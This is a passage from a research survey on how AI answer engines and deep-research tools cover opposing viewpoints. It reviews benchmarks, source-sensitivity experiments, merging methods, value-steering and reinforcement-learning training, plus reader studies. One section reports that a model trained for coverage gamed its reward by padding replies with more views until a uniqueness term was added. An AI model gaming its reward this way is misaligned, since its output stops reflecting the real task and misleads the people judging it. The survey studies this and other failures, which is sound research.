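*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how whole systems answer debate questions. It tested ordinary answer engines and "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write longer reports, on 168 questions based on ProCon, a website of arguments for and against public issues. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. The results date from August 2025.

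| System | One-sided answers | Average number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 142 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 30 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 35 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 24 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 37 |

Perplexity's deep-research mode did better than its ordinary search, which gave one-sided answers to more than 83 per cent of the questions. These rates are striking because a report of 142 statements would pass the test with just one opposing sentence, which may have helped GPT-5.

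The wording of the questions probably made the rates higher than they would be for someone who asked for the main views. One question asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a one-sided answer does what that user asked. But the wording is realistic, and GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. Two people with opposite beliefs could therefore each get a long, well-referenced report that agrees with them.

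A newer test, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), measures how thoroughly such tools cover a subject by comparing their reports with networks of knowledge drawn from Wikipedia. The best of 16 deep-research agents covered 57 per cent of the topics and facts in these networks, but a report could cover them all and still be one-sided.

### How far the sources move the model

The sources an assistant finds can also change which side it takes. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, asked models to choose a side on up to 107 issues, also from ProCon. The models saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides. The questions used neutral wording, so any shift came from the arguments.

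Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. After reading only arguments in favour, it supported removal every time, and after reading only arguments against, it opposed removal 97 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, negatively after reading only arguments against it. When one argument in favour was added, it did so 6.7 per cent of the time. An assistant could therefore reach the opposite conclusion if a search program ranks the page containing that argument too low.

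The overall "open-mindedness" score for an issue is

100 × Σ w |p − p₀| / 9,

where p₀ is the share of answers in favour without arguments and p the share with them. The sum includes only the sets of arguments that changed the model's majority position. The weight w is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three against one and 3 for a balanced set. If support falls from 67 to 14 per cent after three arguments against and one in favour, that set adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum.

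Across all issues, Claude Opus 4 scored highest of the five models tested, at 7.14 out of 100. However, 100 is not a realistic maximum, since a model that began fully on one side, always followed the majority of the arguments and ignored balanced sets would score only 33.

Supplying any arguments, even a balanced set, also stopped Claude Opus 4 from refusing to take a side on gun control. Without them, it refused 83 per cent of the time. A developer who tests for neutrality with search turned off could therefore get a misleading result. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025. Its prompts forced a choice, so it doesn't show how supplied arguments change the views a model lists when asked for several.

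### When the sources are skewed

Ratio fairness makes sense when the sources are what the user wants to know about. If 300 parents write to a school about phones, a summary of their letters should reflect how many of them want a ban. Search results are different because they depend on the query, the ranking and who publishes most. If six of the ten pages an assistant found repeated the same press release from a campaign for phone bans, a summary that matched its sources would give 60 per cent of its space to one organisation.

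Equal fairness would limit the campaign's share, but it would give a view from one unreliable website as much space as one from careful research. Zhang and colleagues also allow users to set any other target for the shares. The target could be based on the evidence or a survey, depending on the question, but it has to come from something other than the pages the assistant retrieved.

ConflictScore has a similar weakness, because it counts every source equally. In one TruthfulQA example, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After feedback about conflicting sources, it changed its answer because several pages said that chewing gum was illegal. When a model first rated the sources' trustworthiness, accuracy on the whole test rose only from 85.0 to 85.2 per cent.

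Developers could instead run two checks. The first compares the retrieved pages with a reference set of viewpoints from other sources, and the second compares the summary with the retrieved pages. In the phone example, the pages contain four of the eight viewpoints, and the summary includes three of those four. Four of the five missing viewpoints were already absent from the pages, so even a perfect summary would have left out half of the eight.

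## Ways to widen or correct the selection

The easiest way to get more views is to change the request, while asking the people who hold them takes the most effort. In between, a developer can merge several answers, combine several models or retrain one. Experiments on these methods mostly measure coverage and seldom check whether people hold the added views, how much space each view gets, or whether its holders would accept the wording.

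### Changing the request

The simplest change is to instruct the model to reflect diverse views. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested such an instruction with eight models on health questions, each with a list of about seven values. The instruction raised the average share of these values that replies covered from 26.1 to 30.5 per cent, or roughly one extra value in every three replies. Coverage rose by 2 to 14 percentage points for seven models and fell slightly for one.

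This is compatible with Yao's finding that a similar instruction barely widened the range of opinions across many replies, because a concern that an instruction adds to one reply may already appear in others.

Naming the angles to cover may widen the range of viewpoints a model includes. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* compares a basic request for an analysis of a topic with one from its OvertonBench test that names six angles, such as the ethical and the economic. With the angles named, coverage scores out of 100 rose from 21.0 to 27.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and from 16.6 to 27.2 for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. However, the basic request also limited the model to one paragraph, so some of the gain may have come from allowing longer answers.

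A user could instead ask the model to start from the people affected. For the car-free streets, the model would list the groups the plan affects, give each group's main reason for supporting or opposing it, remove repeats, and only then write the reply. The nearest evidence is Yao's finding that one-sentence roles widened the range more than other simple changes did. But adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation narrowed the range on three of the seven models. Varying the roles therefore probably helps a list of stakeholders more than describing each one in detail. The model still has to guess what each group thinks, though, and the persona studies show that such guesses can become caricatures.

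Asking the model to attach a probability to each answer seems to add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 67 per cent of the known answers to simple questions within its first 20 attempts when the prompt asked for all of them, and 62 per cent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. The questions had many correct answers and did not involve disputes.

Users can also leave their own opinion out of the request, since Mundada and colleagues found that models omit more opposing views when given the user's opinion.

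*Argument Collapse* reports many unmatched arguments, which suggests that none of these requests improves validity much. The requests also leave the model to decide how much space to give each view.

### Merging several answers

A developer can collect several replies to the same question, split them into single opinions, remove the duplicates and have a model write one reply from what remains. This helps only if the replies differ. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that one reply from an aligned model already contains much of the content of several shorter replies from its base model. Choosing words more randomly does little to vary the replies. Yao found a negligible effect, and Majer and colleagues found that personas widened the range of topics in book reviews more than randomness did.

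Changing how the model produces its opinions works better. Yao compared three set-ups:

1. separate replies to the question;
2. a three-round interview, in which a neutral follow-up asks for further thoughts;
3. a three-round discussion among five personas.

The set-ups produced largely different opinions, so combining them gave a wider range than the best set-up alone. The combined answers of different models also covered far more than any single model's in both *Argument Collapse* and the OvertonBench study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

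Those pooled results count everything in the separate answers, and a merged reply may lose some of it. Merging could improve validity if the developer kept only views that at least two models produced. But that rule would also remove rare views, which a single model is most likely to miss. Generating five replies and merging them also takes at least six model runs instead of one.

### Modular Pluralism

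In Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), *Modular Pluralism*, the variety comes from small models with different training. The system works in three steps:

1. The developers make six copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and train each on news or social media from the left, centre or right.
2. Each of these "community models" comments on the user's question.
3. A larger main model receives the question and all six comments, and writes one reply.

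The main model needs no retraining, so the method also works with closed models such as ChatGPT. A developer who finds that a community is missing can train another small model and add it.

Feng and colleagues report that the system raised coverage of values by 68.5 per cent on average, a relative gain from a low base. ChatGPT's replies covered 29 per cent of the listed values with the six community models, and 38 per cent when the researchers added models trained on descriptions of cultural norms from different continents.

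Much of the variety is lost in the last step. On average, the final reply reflected only 51.2 per cent of the community models' comments, or about three of the six. About a third of the sentences in the replies contained material that was in none of the comments.

In a later comparison on health questions, Shetty and colleagues found that all eight aligned models did better with a plain instruction than with Modular Pluralism, and seven of the eight did better than Modular Pluralism even with no instruction. In one example, about donating a kidney while having only one, the prompted reply included cultural and religious beliefs, while Modular Pluralism's reply mostly recommended getting medical advice and thinking carefully. Part of the result may be due to Modular Pluralism's use of political news, which is a poor source of views on kidney donation.

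Newer systems keep the idea of separate comments but produce them differently. The method in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) has one model write comments in several roles. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, start from a pool of 31 values, and a program picks the six most relevant to the question. For each value, they change a small model's internal activity h to

ĥ = h + λv,

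where v is a direction associated with the value and λ sets how strongly to push. The small model then writes a comment that favours the value, and a main model merges the six comments.

The table averages the published health scores for the seven main models that both Shetty and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues tested.

| Method | Average share of values covered |
|---|---|
| VISPA | 36.4% |
| Instruction to reflect diverse views | 31.4% |
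| Comments in several roles | 29.9% |
| No special instruction | 26.9% |
| Modular Pluralism | 20.3% |

Zheng and colleagues left the plain instruction out of their comparison, but it comes second here and takes almost no extra work. VISPA's lead is large enough to take seriously, though some of it may come from the test, because the score counts values, which suits a system that picks values and writes about each.

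Modular Pluralism did better on general situations in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, where it scored as high as a prompted GPT-5.4. That version used Qwen3-14B as its main model, but the researchers report no score for that model with a plain prompt, so it's unclear how much the community models contributed.

These scores also don't fall when a reply includes a view that nobody holds. Feng and colleagues warn that someone could train a community model on hateful posts, and that a badly chosen pool of such models could reinforce stereotypes. A model trained on a community's own writing might state its views in more familiar words, but the main model then rewrites them.

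### Training a model to cover more views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* tries to train one small model to give the same breadth of views without being specifically asked. The training rewards replies that match a reference set of views, so its quality depends on that set and on how well a program recognises a match.

The data come from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with views that a language model wrote and people later reviewed. Of 31,028 situations, 16,123 had at least one view that repeated another. The researchers removed repeats in two steps. A fast program flagged pairs with similar meanings, then Qwen3-14B judged each pair three times and the majority decided. The researchers discarded situations with only one or two views left. For those with three or four, Qwen3-14B wrote extra views and people checked them. This left 30,781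 situations with at least five views each.

To compare a reply with these views, another program scores how similar in meaning each pair is. If each generated view simply went to its most similar reference view, several could end up with the same one. The researchers therefore match one to one:

1. Find the most similar pair among all the generated and reference views.
2. Accept it if the similarity is at least 0.70, and remove both views.
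3. Repeat until no remaining pair reaches 0.70.

In a test on paraphrased views, this procedure found every correct match in 94.4 per cent of cases, while the best language model tried as a judge did so in 81.6 per cent. Paraphrases are fairly easy to recognise, so the test is weaker evidence that the program would reject a view that is merely on the same topic.

The reward for a reply is

R = R_cov + R_uniq + R_fmt.

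R_cov rises with the share of reference views that the reply matches, in steps of 0.3, from 0 for no matches to 1.5 for at least 80 per cent. R_uniq depends on the share of the reply's views that are distinct from one another, and is at most 0.3. R_fmt adds up to 0.2 for following the required format, which is a list of views followed by a readable summary.

Suppose the reference set for the car-free streets has three views, which concern cleaner air, lost trade and exemptions for disabled drivers. The table leaves out the format reward.

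| Views in the reply | R_cov | R_uniq | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air, less pollution, lost trade | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Cleaner air, lost trade | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Cleaner air, lost trade, exemptions | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| The same three, plus five different views that match nothing | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

During training, the model writes a group of replies to the same question. The training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The advantage of reply i is

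Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Because extra views can't lower coverage, a model can game this reward by writing more. When the researchers left out R_uniq, the replies kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, whereas with R_uniq their length levelled off. On questions with five reference views, R_uniq raised the share of distinct views from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent without lowering coverage. Giving it as much weight as R_cov cut the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7, so the researchers kept the weight of R_cov at five times that of R_uniq.

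R_uniq discourages repetition but not padding with different views that nobody holds, as the last row of the table shows. In one published example, the model listed ten views on playing video games when there is no work to do, but questions of that type had only five reference views, so its validity could be at most 5/10 = 0.50. Some near-repeats also remain, such as "rule of law" and "duty to uphold the law" in a reply about stealing from a corrupt government.

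Adding validity to the reward would close this loophole, but it would also penalise sensible arguments missing from the reference set. Because a language model wrote most of that set, the training already teaches one model to reproduce the range of views another generated. The researchers acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

The next table compares trained models with models prompted with the request for six angles. "B" stands for billions of parameters. The researchers' own test uses an entailment program and gives scores out of 100. OvertonBench uses the changed instructions, under which the judge accepts a person's view as one among several.

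| Model | Own test, prompted | Own test, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | – | 0.389 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

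Even the smallest trained model beat GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test. But that test's questions and reference views come from the same collection as the training data, so the trained models had learned what kind of view to list and how to phrase it. On OvertonBench, which uses opinions that people wrote themselves, the trained Qwen3-8B scored slightly below GPT-5.4, and two of the smaller trained models scored below Modular Pluralism. Training still improved all four models. Qwen3-8B gained 0.091, which is impressive for a model of its size, but its replies covered fewer than half of the opinion groups.

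The training does little to weight views by how common or well supported they are, and in the published examples each view gets about one sentence. GPT-5.4 also rated the replies for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, but these ratings don't show whether people would recognise their own view in the replies. Political Consistency Training, by contrast, rewards equal treatment of two sides but not the inclusion of a third.

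The trained models list several views before writing a summary. The summaries from the three smaller models averaged 314 to 349 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism and 897 for GPT-OSS-20B. In the published examples, the list is about as long as the summary. A product could hide the list from readers, but the model would still have to write it.

### Asking the people concerned

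Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Chua and colleagues collected people's own views or their judgments of replies in order to evaluate models. A developer could also use such contributions to write a reply:

1. People from each group concerned write down their position and main reason.
2. The developer merges the duplicates, with a model's help.
3. Members of each group check the list for missing or badly worded views.
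4. A model writes the reply from the list.
5. Members check the passage about their own view.

Of the methods here, only this one could improve coverage, validity, weight and wording together. The first step finds views that a model would miss and shows that someone holds them. Votes show how common each view is, and the last step catches caricatures. Voting can't settle factual questions, so someone would still have to check the claims.

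Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic labels are useful for defining whom to ask, but that a developer shouldn't assume each group has one standard view. If a council asks ten disabled residents about car-free streets, it should expect several viewpoints and list them separately.

The main drawback is the number of participants needed. OvertonBench had about 1,200, so repeating it at the same depth for five separate groups would take about 6,000. That might be reasonable for questions that millions of people ask, and a council could do it for a single plan, but it can't work for every question someone might type.

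### How readers respond

More views don't necessarily improve readers' understanding. Tarvirdians and colleagues tested their two ways of choosing viewpoints on 63 people, who each read five texts about hunting. The system showed the texts one at a time and asked five questions about each. Readers saw an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of concept and stance when the system chose texts by their stance on five concepts, compared with 11.0 when it used a single scale.

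Afterwards, each reader tried to recall one text's stance on all five concepts. Those who had seen the broader selection got 48.7 per cent right and the others 43.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The broader selection also didn't lead readers to give fuller reasons in their written answers. The study was small, covered one topic and recruited people through personal networks, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Taking part also required much more effort than reading a reply, since each person had to write 25 answers, and 16 of the 79 people who began did not finish.

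The way a reply presents views may affect readers' respect for the people who hold them more than it affects readers' own opinions. In an experiment in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants read AI-written stories about people's views on a civic issue. Stories that emphasised lived experience produced more respect and trust than stories dominated by opinions, but did not measurably shift readers' own positions. Several readers were upset to learn that AI had written the stories. If a reply keeps the mother's account of her diabetic son's phone instead of listing "medical needs", her opponents might therefore respect her more, provided the account is real and readers know where it came from.

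Repeated rewriting can make a balanced text seem less fair. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read arguments on both sides of a debate about data privacy, either in the original or after AI models had rewritten the text in a chain of about a hundred steps. Readers of the final version were less likely to agree that it presented multiple perspectives fairly, but no less likely to think that both sides were making reasonable choices. A system that merges several answers adds only a few such steps, so any loss should be much smaller.

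Tarvirdians and colleagues also found that readers were least accurate about concepts on which either the reader or the text had taken no position, and more accurate where the reader and the text openly disagreed. A reply could help by stating what a view leaves open, for example that some opponents of hunting have no objection to hunters themselves.
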